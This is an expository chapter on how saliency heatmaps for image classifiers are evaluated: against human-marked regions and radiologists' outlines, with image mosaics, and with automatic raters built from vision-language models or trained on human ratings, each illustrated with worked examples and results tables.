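The pointing game needs no threshold because it uses only the hottest pixel. A heatmap scores a hit if that pixel is inside the reference region, and the hit rate is the share of heatmaps that score a hit. In the 100-pixel example, a pixel chosen at random would score a hit 20% of the time.

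The pointing game checks only whether the hottest pixel of a heatmap falls inside the marked region. It therefore tolerates coarse heatmaps and blurred boundaries, which suits conditions whose edges radiologists find hard to draw. But if the marked region is a dog, a heatmap with its hottest pixel on the dog counts as a hit even if the rest of the colour is on the grass. When two spots are nearly equal in value, a tiny change can turn a hit into a miss.

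*Beyond Diagnosis* (2025) adapted the game to multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. Each model had to name the grid cell that contained the disease. The answer counted as a hit if at least half of the cell lay inside the radiologists' outline. In 4.4% of the images, no cell met that condition, so any overlap counted. This tests whether a model can state where a disease is, but the location it names may differ from the part of the image that led to its diagnosis.

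Other scores use the heatmap's full range of values. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) used two of them to compare heatmaps with human attention maps from VQA-HAT, a dataset in which people sharpened parts of a blurred photograph to answer a question about it. Shen used only questions with maps from at least three people and averaged the maps for each question. The heatmaps explained a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen-VL 2.5, a model that answers questions about images in free text.

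Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) measures how hot the heatmap is where human attention was strongest:

$$\mathrm{NSS} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(i,j)\in B}\frac{R_{ij}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

*R<sub>ij</sub>* is the heatmap's value at row *i* and column *j*, μ is the map's average, and σ is its standard deviation. *B* is the set of positions where human attention was in the top 5%. Suppose a heatmap has an average of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and its values at the three positions in *B* are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. These values are 3, 1 and −1 standard deviations from the average, so NSS is the mean of those numbers, which is 1. A score of zero means that the heatmap is, on average, no hotter at the positions in *B* than elsewhere. To compute NSS, the researcher has to choose a threshold for the human map but not for the heatmap.

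Spearman rank correlation compares only how the two maps rank positions from hottest to coldest, so neither map needs a threshold. A negative value means positions ranked high in one map tend to rank low in the other.

| Method | NSS | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GLIMPSE, Shen's own method | 1.014 | 0.250 |
| TMME, last 12 layers | 0.591 | 0.171 |
| Raw attention | 0.485 | 0.015 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.267 | 0.020 |
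| Attention rollout | −0.082 | −0.010 |
| TMME, all layers | −0.205 | −0.153 |

Raw attention uses the weights with which the model combines information from different parts of its input, and rollout combines these weights across layers. TMME and GLIMPSE also use gradients. Raw attention has a fairly good NSS but a rank correlation close to zero. Its heatmap tends to have high values in the few places where people concentrated, but its ranking of the rest of the image is almost unrelated to theirs. A paper that reported only the NSS would therefore make the method look much better than one that reported only the rank correlation.

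The scores also depend on details of the heatmap method. TMME went from worst to second best when Shen used only the last 12 layers. Shen also cites an earlier study that used a different method on the same dataset, found a rank correlation of −0.20 and concluded that such models attend to very different regions than people do. Shen's score of 0.250 suggests that the negative correlation was partly due to the method, although the two studies explained different models and may have used different questions.

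Low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the heatmap or the model is wrong. When people were asked what type of tennis court a photograph showed, they concentrated on the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines. The model correctly answered "clay", and the surface is surely better evidence for that answer than the player is.

### A benchmark of human attention

An earlier paper, *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* (Mohseni, Block and Ragan, 2021), compares marked regions with ratings in the most detail. It extended the 2018 benchmark to 1,100 photographs and 400 texts. Ten crowd workers drew around the areas of each photograph that explained the object named in the label. As before, the researchers trimmed the marks to the object's outline, then combined the ten sets into one mask that gives more weight to pixels that more people chose.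 For animals, the faces usually received the most weight.

For their experiments, Mohseni and colleagues used 100 photographs of cats and dogs, with Grad-CAM heatmaps for VGG-19, an older convolutional network. They scored each heatmap by its mean absolute error, the average difference between heatmap and mask:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|h_i - m_i|$$

Here *h<sub>i</sub>* and *m<sub>i</sub>* are the values of the heatmap and the mask at pixel *i*, both between 0 and 1, and *N* is the number of pixels. Suppose seven of the ten people marked a cat's ear, giving it a weight of 0.7 in the mask, and the heatmap's value there is 0.9. The error there is 0.2. An ordinary outline would give the ear a weight of 1, and the error would be 0.1.

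This measure keeps the differences between hot and warm areas that a threshold removes. But if the average includes the whole image, an empty map scores well, as it does on pixel accuracy. Its error would be only 0.20 in the 100-pixel example. Mohseni and colleagues write that a heatmap that doesn't overlap the marked region has an error of 1, which suggests that they left out the shared background or rescaled the result.

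Scores based on the ten-person masks correlated at 0.896 with scores based on plain outlines. To see which came closer to people's opinions, the researchers asked 200 other crowd workers to rate the heatmaps from one to ten. Their ratings correlated at 0.428 with the mask-based scores and at 0.268 with the outline-based scores. Asking people which parts matter therefore seems worthwhile, but even the mask-based scores account for only about 18% of the variation in ratings. Some of the rest is probably noise in the ratings.

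Mohseni and colleagues found three signs of bias in the ratings:

- No participant rated any heatmap below 3, although several heatmaps scored below 0.3 out of 1 against both kinds of mask. These were photographs with more than one cat or dog, where the heatmap highlighted only one of them.
- People were more critical of heatmaps that missed parts of the object than of heatmaps that highlighted the background. The fitted line between ratings and error had a slope of −0.306 for the first kind of mistake and −0.121 for the second.
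- People rated LIME's blocky patches differently from Grad-CAM's smooth colours, and the benchmark scores did not explain the difference. Grad-CAM generally received the higher ratings.

The first result may reflect a weakness in the benchmark, because one cat is enough to justify the label "cat". The third compares two separate rounds of rating, so it may partly reflect differences between the participants. The second is more convincing because Zhao and colleagues later found the same leniency towards maps that cover too much. It is also the most troubling for anyone trying to find faulty models, because when a model relies on a watermark or on the grass, its heatmap highlights the background, and raters tend to forgive this kind of error even though pixel precision detects it.

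All of this evidence comes from images of cats and dogs, one network and crowd workers. Mohseni and colleagues also say that they assume the heatmaps are faithful and that their benchmark does not test this.

### Heatmaps beside radiologists

A low overlap score is hard to judge without knowing how well a person would score. CheXlocalize, a chest X-ray benchmark from 2022, provides that comparison. Two radiologists outlined the visible signs of ten conditions, and their outlines serve as the reference regions. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same conditions and marked the most representative point for each. The test set has 668 X-rays from 500 patients.

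The CheXlocalize researchers tested seven heatmap methods. Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network often used for X-rays, performed best overall. The researchers scored only X-rays that had the condition and for which the network had produced a heatmap region, so missed diagnoses did not lower the score. *MedicalPatchNet* includes missed and false diagnoses in its average IoU, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.

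| Condition | IoU | Hit rate in the pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | Grad-CAM 24.0% below radiologists | Grad-CAM 29.4% below radiologists |
| Lung lesion | Grad-CAM 76.2% below radiologists | Grad-CAM 65.9% below radiologists |
| Support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers | 0.163 for Grad-CAM | 0.355 for Grad-CAM, above 0.9 for radiologists |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.720 for radiologists | Above 0.9 for radiologists |
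| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) | Grad-CAM 128.1% above radiologists | No significant advantage for Grad-CAM |

Grad-CAM had a significantly lower IoU than the radiologists for five conditions and a significantly lower hit rate for seven. The result for consolidation, which seems to favour the heatmaps, mainly reflects how little the two groups of radiologists agreed on its boundaries. Even for cardiomegaly, where they agreed most, the second group's IoU with the first was only 0.720. An IoU of 0.6 might therefore be poor for a photograph of a cat but excellent for an X-ray.

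Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, long or irregular in shape. This is unsurprising because the researchers had to stretch a 14 by 14 grid over X-rays about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell was over 140 pixels across. The network recognised support devices almost perfectly, yet the heatmaps rarely highlighted them. Either the network relied on something else in the image or Grad-CAM failed to show what the network used, and the overlap score can't show which.

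Newer work confirms the gap. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on X-rays from three sites. On 520 findings from CheXlocalize, the hottest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for a vision transformer. The radiologists' points did so 88.8% of the time. Across all marked findings, the hit rates were lower than this at every site:

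| X-rays | Marked findings | DenseNet-121 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14, the training hospital | 191 | 0.487 | 0.188 |
| Stanford | 827 | 0.541 | 0.368 |
| Hanoi | 1,243 | 0.327 | 0.224 |

The sites differ in their mix of findings, and only Stanford had outlines instead of boxes, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of a new hospital. The condition mattered more than the site. DenseNet-121's maps hit the marked region for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at the training hospital, but for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening (a thickened lung lining) in Hanoi.

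Chapagai and colleagues also checked whether positive findings were more likely to be correct when the heatmap was concentrated on the chest. They divided the share of the heatmap's total value that fell inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covered, so an even map scores 1. At the training hospital, this score was no better than chance at separating DenseNet-121's correct findings from its false alarms. In Hanoi, it worked somewhat better, but still less well than the network's own confidence score.

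The high hit rate for enlarged hearts may be less impressive than it looks, because the heart is in nearly the same place in every chest X-ray. To test how much of a heatmap's score comes from such regularities, Qiu drew a box around the highlighted area, kept its size, and moved it to a shifted position, a random position or the centre of the image. For enlarged hearts, a box in a fixed position met the loosest overlap standard every time. Grad-CAM and its predecessor, class activation mapping, beat the best of the moved boxes on only two to four of the other seven findings marked in ChestX-ray14. On CheXlocalize, they beat the best moved box on two of eight findings, while the three radiologists beat it on four to seven.

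Qiu also shows that a heatmap can score better on overlap while being less faithful to the classifier. Qiu's method, PACE, multiplies the classifier's class activation map by a second map, which shows where an X-ray looks unusual compared with 1,000 others. A separate network, trained without disease labels, produces this second map. In an exploratory comparison with boxes of matched size, PACE improved strict overlap with the radiologists' marks on both datasets. But when Qiu covered patches of the X-rays and measured how the classifier's score changed, PACE matched those changes less well than Grad-CAM or class activation mapping did.

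## Using image mosaics when no region has been marked

Many image datasets record only a label for each photograph, but labels are enough to evaluate a heatmap with a mosaic. A researcher joins four photographs in a two-by-two grid, two from a target class and two from other classes, and generates a heatmap for the target class. Any importance the heatmap assigns to the two target photographs counts as right, and the rest counts as wrong.

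In *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021) used mosaics to avoid a weakness of perturbation checks. Deleting or blurring pixels produces images unlike anything the network saw in training, so a change in its output may be due to the odd image rather than the missing evidence. In a mosaic, each photograph keeps its normal size and content, and only the borders between photographs are unusual. The researchers shuffled the photographs' positions because Grad-CAM scored higher when the two target photographs were next to each other, especially in the top row.

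The two target photographs act as a very loose reference region. Importance on the train tracks beside a locomotive counts as correct in a mosaic, even though the tracks fall outside the locomotive's outline. Placing the photographs at random also removes the advantage that a fixed box had on X-rays of enlarged hearts. A heatmap that always highlighted the centre of the mosaic would have about half its importance on the target photographs, which is the chance level.

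### The four cells

Some methods give a pixel a positive value if it raises the score for the chosen class and a negative value if it lowers that score. The 2021 study treated negative values as zero and left them for future work. *A Confusion Matrix for Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods* (Arias-Duart, Mariotti and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Attribution Confusion Matrix, which resembles the pixel matrix but sums importance values.

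Suppose the target class is "tabby" and a heatmap hands out 100 units of importance:

| | On the tabby photographs | On the other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive importance | 60 (true positive) | 20 (false positive) |
| Negative importance | 5 (false negative) | 15 (true negative) |

The usual measures follow from these sums:

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, or Focus score | 60 / (60 + 20) | 0.75 | Share of the positive importance that lies on the tabbies |
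| Recall | 60 / (60 + 5) | 0.92 | Share of the importance on the tabbies that is positive |
| Specificity | 15 / (15 + 20) | 0.43 | Share of the importance on the other photographs that is negative |
| Accuracy | (60 + 15) / 100 | 0.75 | Share of all importance that has the right sign for its place |

These sums must use the magnitude of negative importance, so 5 and 15 rather than −5 and −15. Fresz and colleagues, who extended the set of measures in 2024, say in their text that the scores use magnitudes, but their printed definitions add the signed values. Code that followed those definitions would give a recall of 60/55, or 1.09, and a specificity of −15/5, or −3. The accuracy would be 45/60, which happens to be 0.75 again, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the mistake.

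Recall is meaningless for a method that never outputs negative values. Grad-CAM sets them to zero, so its false negatives are always zero and its recall is always 1, even if it colours all four photographs equally. Its specificity is 0 whenever it colours any part of the wrong photographs, and its accuracy equals its precision. Fresz and colleagues therefore report only precision for Grad-CAM, LIME and two other methods.

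Recall also differs from recall in the pixel matrix, which falls if the heatmap misses part of the marked region. In a mosaic, a heatmap can miss one of the two tabbies completely and still have a recall of 1.

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024), which adapts mosaics to text, states a further assumption behind specificity, that evidence against the target class should lie in the items from other classes. This is reasonable for film reviews that are either positive or negative, since praise counts against "negative". It is less convincing for a network with 1,000 classes, because a photograph of a car may provide no evidence for or against "tabby". A heatmap with 98 positive units on the tabbies, 2 on the cars and no negative units has a precision of 0.98 and a specificity of 0, yet there may be nothing wrong with it.

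### Comparing heatmap methods

In the Focus study, Arias-Duart and colleagues first checked that the score depends on the explained model. They made 2,812 mosaics of cats and dogs and computed Grad-CAM heatmaps for "cat". The average Focus score was 0.94 with a trained VGG16 network and 0.49 when random numbers replaced everything the network had learned. In a second test on three networks, randomising only the top layer lowered the average to about 0.5. The score would not have fallen like this for a method that only traced the animals' outlines.

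They then compared six methods on three networks and four datasets. These are the average scores for three of the twelve combinations, with each network's accuracy in brackets:

| Method | ResNet-18, cats and dogs (98.8%) | VGG16, indoor scenes (69.5%) | AlexNet, ImageNet (36.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.97 | Not tested | Not tested |
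| Grad-CAM++ | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

LRP divides the class score among the inputs of each layer in turn, working back to the pixels. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that gives more weight to positive gradients. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients as the image changes step by step from black to the photograph, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image.

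Grad-CAM scored highest in eight of the twelve combinations. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad often scored close to chance, and Arias-Duart and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps from these two methods hardly depend on the class.

Integrated Gradients' low Focus scores may reflect noise at the pixel level more than a failure to distinguish classes. Grad-CAM, applied at the last convolutional layer, explains only the final steps of the network, while Integrated Gradients traces the output all the way back to the pixels. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) compared methods at the same layer, using grids of four photographs from four different classes. At the last layer, Integrated Gradients found the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM. On one network, VGG11, the pixel-level maps from Integrated Gradients beat Grad-CAM at its usual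 layer after they were blurred.

The type of data matters too. In Mariotti and colleagues' text mosaics, which join sentences from different classes, Integrated Gradients had the highest average accuracy on two of three datasets, with 0.92 on short film reviews and 0.94 on tweets labelled by emotion. LIME led on the third, longer film reviews, with 0.85 against 0.83. Results on text are little help in choosing a method for images, and vice versa.

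### Whether the rankings hold from one mosaic to the next

An average over thousands of mosaics can hide large differences between them. Fresz and colleagues tested this by treating each mosaic as a rater that ranks the methods, and then computing Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement among human raters. They used three sets of mosaics. One combined tabbies with sports cars, which are easy to tell apart. Another combined Bernese with Greater Swiss mountain dogs, which look alike to most people. The third drew on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with ten mosaics for each. For precision, with eight methods, the results were:

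| Mosaics | ResNet-50 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|
| Tabbies and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Two breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |

By the usual convention, agreement for ResNet-50 was strong on the easy pair and acceptable on ImageNet. For VGG11 it was below the acceptable level in every case, so a ranking based on a few mosaics could easily change if different ones were used. The best method also depended on the network. On ImageNet, LIME had the highest average precision with ResNet-50 but only the fifth highest with VGG11.

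Fresz and colleagues could also compute the other measures for the four methods that output negative values. Agreement was often higher on these measures than on precision, which they count as an advantage. On the mountain dogs with ResNet-50, alpha was 0.98 for recall but only 0.24 for precision. This advantage is probably smaller than it seems, because methods differ in how much negative importance they output, and one that outputs hardly any will have a recall near 1 on every mosaic. The ranking is then very stable, but it reflects how much negative importance each method outputs, not how well it finds the evidence.

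No method did well on every measure, so which method a paper recommends can depend on the measures it reports. B-cos networks, which have a built-in heatmap, had high precision but the lowest specificity, close to 0, because they gave almost no negative importance. Integrated Gradients stayed near 0.5 on most measures. Fresz and colleagues recommend LRP and SHAP for ImageNet as the best compromise, although every method's average specificity there was below 0.6 with ResNet-50.

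### Do mosaics measure faithfulness?

Both the Focus study and the Attribution Confusion Matrix present their scores as measures of faithfulness. Nobody rates the heatmaps or marks a region, so the scores avoid some of the biases of human raters. But they measure faithfulness only if the model being explained can separate the classes and its evidence comes from the photographs with the right label.

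The first condition often holds only in part. On the mosaics of tabbies and sports cars, ResNet-50's top answer was one of those two classes only 44.5% of the time, although each class was among its top five answers in about three quarters of the mosaics. Fresz and colleagues consider this good enough. A low score may be due to the model or the heatmap, so they want researchers to report the model's accuracy next to the mosaic scores. Mariotti and colleagues instead build mosaics only from sentences that the model classified correctly. When they used misclassified sentences, the scores were lower and varied more.

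A network can classify every photograph in a grid correctly and still use evidence from one photograph when scoring the class of another. Rao and colleagues used only photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence, but one grid included two dogs of different breeds. Covering parts of the second dog changed the score for the first dog's breed, so the network was using both. A faithful heatmap would highlight both dogs and get a lower score as a result.

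Arias-Duart and colleagues use this problem to find faults. They find the pairs of classes with the lowest Focus scores and have a person inspect the best and worst mosaics for each pair. For "peacock", one mosaic with iguanas scored 0.82 and another 0.49. In the second, some of the colour fell on the round patch on the iguana's jowl, which looks like the eyespots on a peacock's feathers. For "classroom", the score fell from 0.85 to 0.60 when one classroom photograph showed no tables. Their remedy is to add training photographs that break the association, such as peacocks without visible eyespots or classrooms without tables.

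This use is plausible, but it means interpreting a low score as a fault in the model, whereas comparing methods means interpreting it as a fault in the heatmap. Arias-Duart and colleagues chose Grad-CAM for the search because it had scored well, so the case for that choice is only as strong as the score is reliable.

For a firmer test, Rao and colleagues changed the network so that they knew which photographs could affect its output. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own final classification step. They also put photographs of the same class in two opposite corners. Grad-CAM highlighted both, although only one could affect the score. This happens because Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the whole grid and applies the resulting weight wherever the same feature appears. In an ordinary mosaic, the Focus score would count this error as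 correct, because both photographs would belong to the target class.

Gradient methods such as Integrated Gradients were almost perfect on Rao and colleagues' test, since a photograph that can't affect the output has a gradient of zero. The same methods were close to random at the pixel level on ordinary grids, so the two tests rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. Rao and colleagues' test is the better evidence about faithfulness, but it can only show that a heatmap highlights something the network could not have used, not whether the colour within the right photograph is in the right place.

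Ordinary mosaics have the same weakness, and it matters most for finding faulty models. For the classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark, a mosaic might contain two watermarked photographs of horses and two unmarked photographs of other things. A heatmap that highlights the watermarks would have a Focus score of 1, but so would one that highlights the horses, which would misrepresent the model. Fresz and colleagues make the same point about backgrounds. If every photograph of a class has a background that no other class shares, a heatmap that highlights the background scores well, and the score doesn't reveal the problem. The score would fall only if some of the other photographs in the mosaic contained the same background.

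They also describe a way to cheat, which is to put all of a heatmap's importance on a single pixel of a target photograph. This gives perfect precision, recall and accuracy, and one negative pixel on another photograph would make specificity perfect too. A user would learn almost nothing from such a map. Its recall in the pixel matrix would be close to zero, but mosaic scores do not measure how much of the evidence a heatmap covers. A heatmap could also get a perfect score without any information from the explained model, because a program could use a different classifier to find the tabbies and colour them in.

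Mosaics can also test a suspected shortcut without a heatmap. In *Assessing Biases through Visual Contexts*, Arias-Duart, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on generated pictures of benches, fire hydrants, planes and mugs in typical surroundings. The network classified every new picture of this kind correctly, but only 65% of pictures with the surroundings replaced by white. The researchers then joined each of 25 bench pictures to five pictures of empty sky. In 44 of the 125 pairs, the network gave "plane" a higher score than "bench". This is direct evidence that the network associates sky with planes, and it doesn't depend on the accuracy of any heatmap method. But the researchers had to suspect the sky beforehand, whereas a heatmap can reveal a cue that nobody suspected.

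## Letting a model do the rating and checking it against people

A mosaic score needs no human raters, but it can't show whether people would find the heatmap of an ordinary photograph convincing. An automatic rater is meant to predict that without a new rating study. Researchers either write instructions for a general-purpose vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, or train a small network on existing human ratings. Either way, they need to check how closely the scores match people's before relying on them.

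### Prompting a vision-language model

Nguyen and colleagues chose the first approach. They worried that the colours of an overlaid heatmap would hide the object from the vision-language model, so they blacked out the unimportant parts of the photograph instead. If *v<sub>xy</sub>* is the heatmap's value at a pixel, between 0 and 1, the mask's value there is:

$$M_{xy} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(\alpha(\beta - v_{xy})\big)}$$

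Multiplying each pixel of the photograph by its mask value gives the masked picture. A pixel with a heatmap value of β keeps half its brightness, and α controls how sharply the brightness changes around that point. With α = 25 and β = 0.4, a pixel with a heatmap value of 0.5 keeps 92% of its brightness, and one with a heatmap value of 0.3 keeps 8%. Raising β to 0.6 leaves less of the photograph visible, because the pixel with a heatmap value of 0.5 then keeps only 8%.

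The vision-language model receives the masked picture and the label that the explained model predicted. It has to describe what is visible, explain whether it fits the label, and give a score from zero to five:

| Score | What the heatmap highlights |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing relevant to the object |
| 1 | Irrelevant areas, with the object missed |
| 2 | Only a small part of the object |
| 3 | The object, but also irrelevant parts or other objects |
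| 4 | Most of the object, with little distraction |
| 5 | The whole object and nothing else |

The scale favours large heatmaps. A map that covers a dog and some grass gets a 3, while a map that covers only the dog's face could get a 2, even though people who marked the evidence in animal photographs usually gave the face the most weight. Human raters are also lenient towards maps that cover too much, so the scale may help the vision-language model match their ratings, including the lenient ones.

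To test the raters, Nguyen and colleagues picked 200 images at random and made Grad-CAM heatmaps for two classifiers, ResNet-18 and MaxViT. They scored the heatmaps themselves and averaged their scores. They computed the Pearson correlation between this average and the scores from two vision-language models and three perturbation measures, which alter the image and record how the prediction changes.

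| Scores compared with the annotators' average | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, masked picture | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o-mini, colour overlay | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, masked picture | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, colour overlay | 0.41 |
| Deletion and insertion | 0.35 |
| Average drop | 0.33 |
| AOPC | 0.16 |

The average correlation between annotators was 0.71.

Both vision-language models matched people's ratings better than the perturbation measures did. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the perturbation measures can't detect whether a heatmap covers the right object. Those measures are meant to test faithfulness, so a low correlation with human opinion doesn't count against them.

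The advantage of masking is uncertain. Masking made almost no difference with GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers used different prompts for masked and overlaid pictures. The overlay prompt, for example, defines a 3 more strictly, as a heatmap that identifies "a limited area" of the object along with some irrelevant parts. Gemini's improvement from 0.41 to 0.50 may therefore be partly due to the wording.

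Masking may more clearly improve the written justifications. The researchers read these and rejected any that contained incorrect information, did not match the predicted object, or did not fit the score. They accepted 86% of GPT-4o-mini's outputs and 79% of Gemini's for masked pictures, compared with 76% and 54% for overlays.

### How close the raters come to people

The correlations may overstate how well the vision-language models would agree with independent raters. The annotators were the researchers who designed the prompts, so they probably applied the same definition of a good heatmap that they had given to the models.

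Nguyen and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.64 for Gemini, with β raised to 0.6. (Their text gives α as 25 for this setting, while their table gives 15.) They found this setting by trying three masks on the same 200 images, and the best of several results is usually worse on new images. The drop might be small here, because a β of 0.7 gave 0.63, which suggests that showing less of the photograph helps. Still, 0.50 is the safer figure for Gemini until someone tests the new setting on other images.

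Small differences between these figures mean little. With 200 images, a correlation of 0.50 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.60. A shorter and a longer prompt with Gemini gave correlations of 0.52 and 0.53, well within that range.

It is tempting to treat 0.71, the correlation between annotators, as the highest value an automatic rater could reach. But that figure compares one person with another, and both sets of scores contain individual errors. The researchers compared the vision-language models with the average of all the annotators, in which individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters when the correlation between single raters is *r*:

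$$R_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

For a perfect predictor of the underlying scores, the ones free of individual errors, the highest correlation is again the square root of the reliability. For *r* = 0.71, the results are:

| Number of annotators | Reliability of their average | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Nguyen and colleagues don't say how many people scored the heatmaps, but their paper has four authors. If all four scored them, the ceiling is about 0.95.

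The same reasoning gives a fairer comparison between the automatic rater and a person. GPT-4o-mini's estimated correlation with the underlying scores is 0.54 divided by 0.95, or 0.57. For a single annotator, the estimate is the square root of 0.71, or 0.84. The automatic rater is therefore further behind a person than it appears from comparing 0.54 with 0.71.

These estimates assume that the annotators were equally reliable and made independent errors.

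### The rater matrix

A high correlation doesn't guarantee good decisions. If an automatic rater gave every heatmap exactly one point less than people did, the correlation would be a perfect 1, but the rater would reject some heatmaps that people accept. To see how often this happens, a researcher can choose a passing score and count the verdicts in a rater matrix. Suppose people and an automatic rater each judge the same 200 heatmaps:

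| | People approve | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater approves | 145 | 25 | 170 |
| Rater rejects | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

The rater agrees with people on 145 + 15 = 160 heatmaps, or 80%. Precision is 145/170, or 0.85, and recall is 145/160, or 0.91. Despite these scores, the rater is poor at finding suspicious heatmaps, because it rejects only 15 of the 40 that people rejected, and half of its own 30 rejections are wrong.

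A program that approved everything would also agree with people 80% of the time, because people approve 80% of the heatmaps. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement, 0.80, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance. The rater approves 85% of the heatmaps and people approve 80%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would approve 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 of the heatmaps and both reject 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, so *p<sub>e</sub>* is 0.71. Kappa is then 0.09/0.29, or 0.31. For the program that approves everything, chance agreement is 0.80, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

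Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on the share of heatmaps that are good. Suppose a rater agrees with people on 90% of good heatmaps and 90% of bad ones. With 100 of each, its kappa is 0.80. With 190 good heatmaps and 10 bad ones, its kappa is only 0.43, even though it still agrees with people on 90% of each kind.

Real ratings often cluster at one end of the scale. In *VisExMEM* (2026), people rated from one to five how well highlighted image regions supported claims about the image. The annotators were within one point of each other 86.9% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.58. The study reports both figures because most ratings were near the top of the scale.

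The share of bad heatmaps caught is the most useful figure for finding faults, but estimating it precisely takes enough bad heatmaps. With only 40, a detection rate of 15/40, or 38%, has a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 53%. Researchers could include more bad heatmaps on purpose, but precision and kappa would then differ from their values in an ordinary collection. Researchers should also choose the passing score on separate images, for the same reason as with the mask settings.

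Reducing every score to a yes or no discards information that a weighted kappa keeps. Kazmierczak and colleagues use a version for five-point ratings that gives two scores differing by *d* points a credit of 1 − *d*²/16. The credit is 0.94 for a difference of one point, 0.75 for two points, and 0 for four points.

### A scorer trained on human ratings

Kazmierczak and colleagues used their human ratings to train an automatic rater, the PASTA score. It works as follows:

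1. Draw the heatmap over the photograph in colour, as the annotators saw it.
2. Pass the result through the image encoder of an existing vision-language model, which turns it into a list of numbers. The encoder stays frozen, meaning that training does not change it.
3. Add the label that the explained model predicted.
4. Pass everything through a small network, which outputs a predicted rating. Only this network learns from the human ratings.

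For explanations made of named concepts, the scorer turns the top 15 concepts into a sentence and uses a text encoder instead. Training penalises the small network for failing to predict the annotators' most common vote and for ranking two explanations in the wrong order. It takes about 17 minutes on one GPU.

The researchers tested the scorer on images and explanation methods that were not used in its training. They randomly chose 70% of the images and 70% of the methods for training, and trained on a rated explanation only if both its image and its method had been chosen. They built the validation and test sets in the same way from the remaining images and methods, and discarded explanations whose image and method belonged to different sets.

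However, the split treats each combination of method and explained model as a separate method, for a total of 46. The scorer could therefore be trained on Grad-CAM maps for ResNet-50 and tested on Grad-CAM maps for a vision transformer, or trained on Grad-CAM and tested on HiResCAM, a close relative. The test is still demanding, but a completely new kind of heatmap might be harder to score.

The best version for Q1 used the encoder from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. These are its results next to those of individual annotators, measured against the most common vote:

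| Question | Weighted kappa, PASTA score | Weighted kappa, one annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Q1: matches my own explanation | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| Q3: easy to understand | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| Q5: changed after a light alteration | 0.18 | 0.85 |

The scorer has learned something about what people like, but it is far from able to replace an annotator. The figures for human agreement are somewhat too high, but this is unlikely to explain such large gaps. Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute the poor results on Q5 to uniform ratings and the uncertainty that the altered images add. A simpler reason may be that the scorer, as they describe it, receives only one heatmap, while Q5 is about how much the heatmap changed.

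Several variations suggest what the score depends on:

| Version of the scorer, Q1 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.471 |
| Without the predicted label | 0.469 |
| Masked picture instead of colour overlay | 0.470 |
| Trained and tested on the average vote | 0.506 |

Removing the predicted label makes almost no difference, which is surprising because human raters need it. The scorer can probably infer the class from the photograph in most cases. But the result also fits a scorer that responds mainly to how a heatmap looks, and such a scorer would be of little use for the helmet map. The masked pictures did not help either, which is another reason to doubt that masking always helps.

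Kazmierczak and colleagues checked the PASTA score against an earlier benchmark that measures how far a heatmap differs from a prediction of what people would mark. They conclude that the two rank the three methods tested consistently. Both rank Guided Backpropagation last, but they differ on first place. The benchmark puts RISE, a method that covers the photograph with random masks, well ahead of Grad-CAM (an error of 0.442 against 0.703), while the PASTA score puts Grad-CAM slightly ahead, with 3.15 against 3.11 for RISE. A comparison of only three methods is weak evidence that the PASTA score works on new methods.

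### What happens when the score becomes the goal

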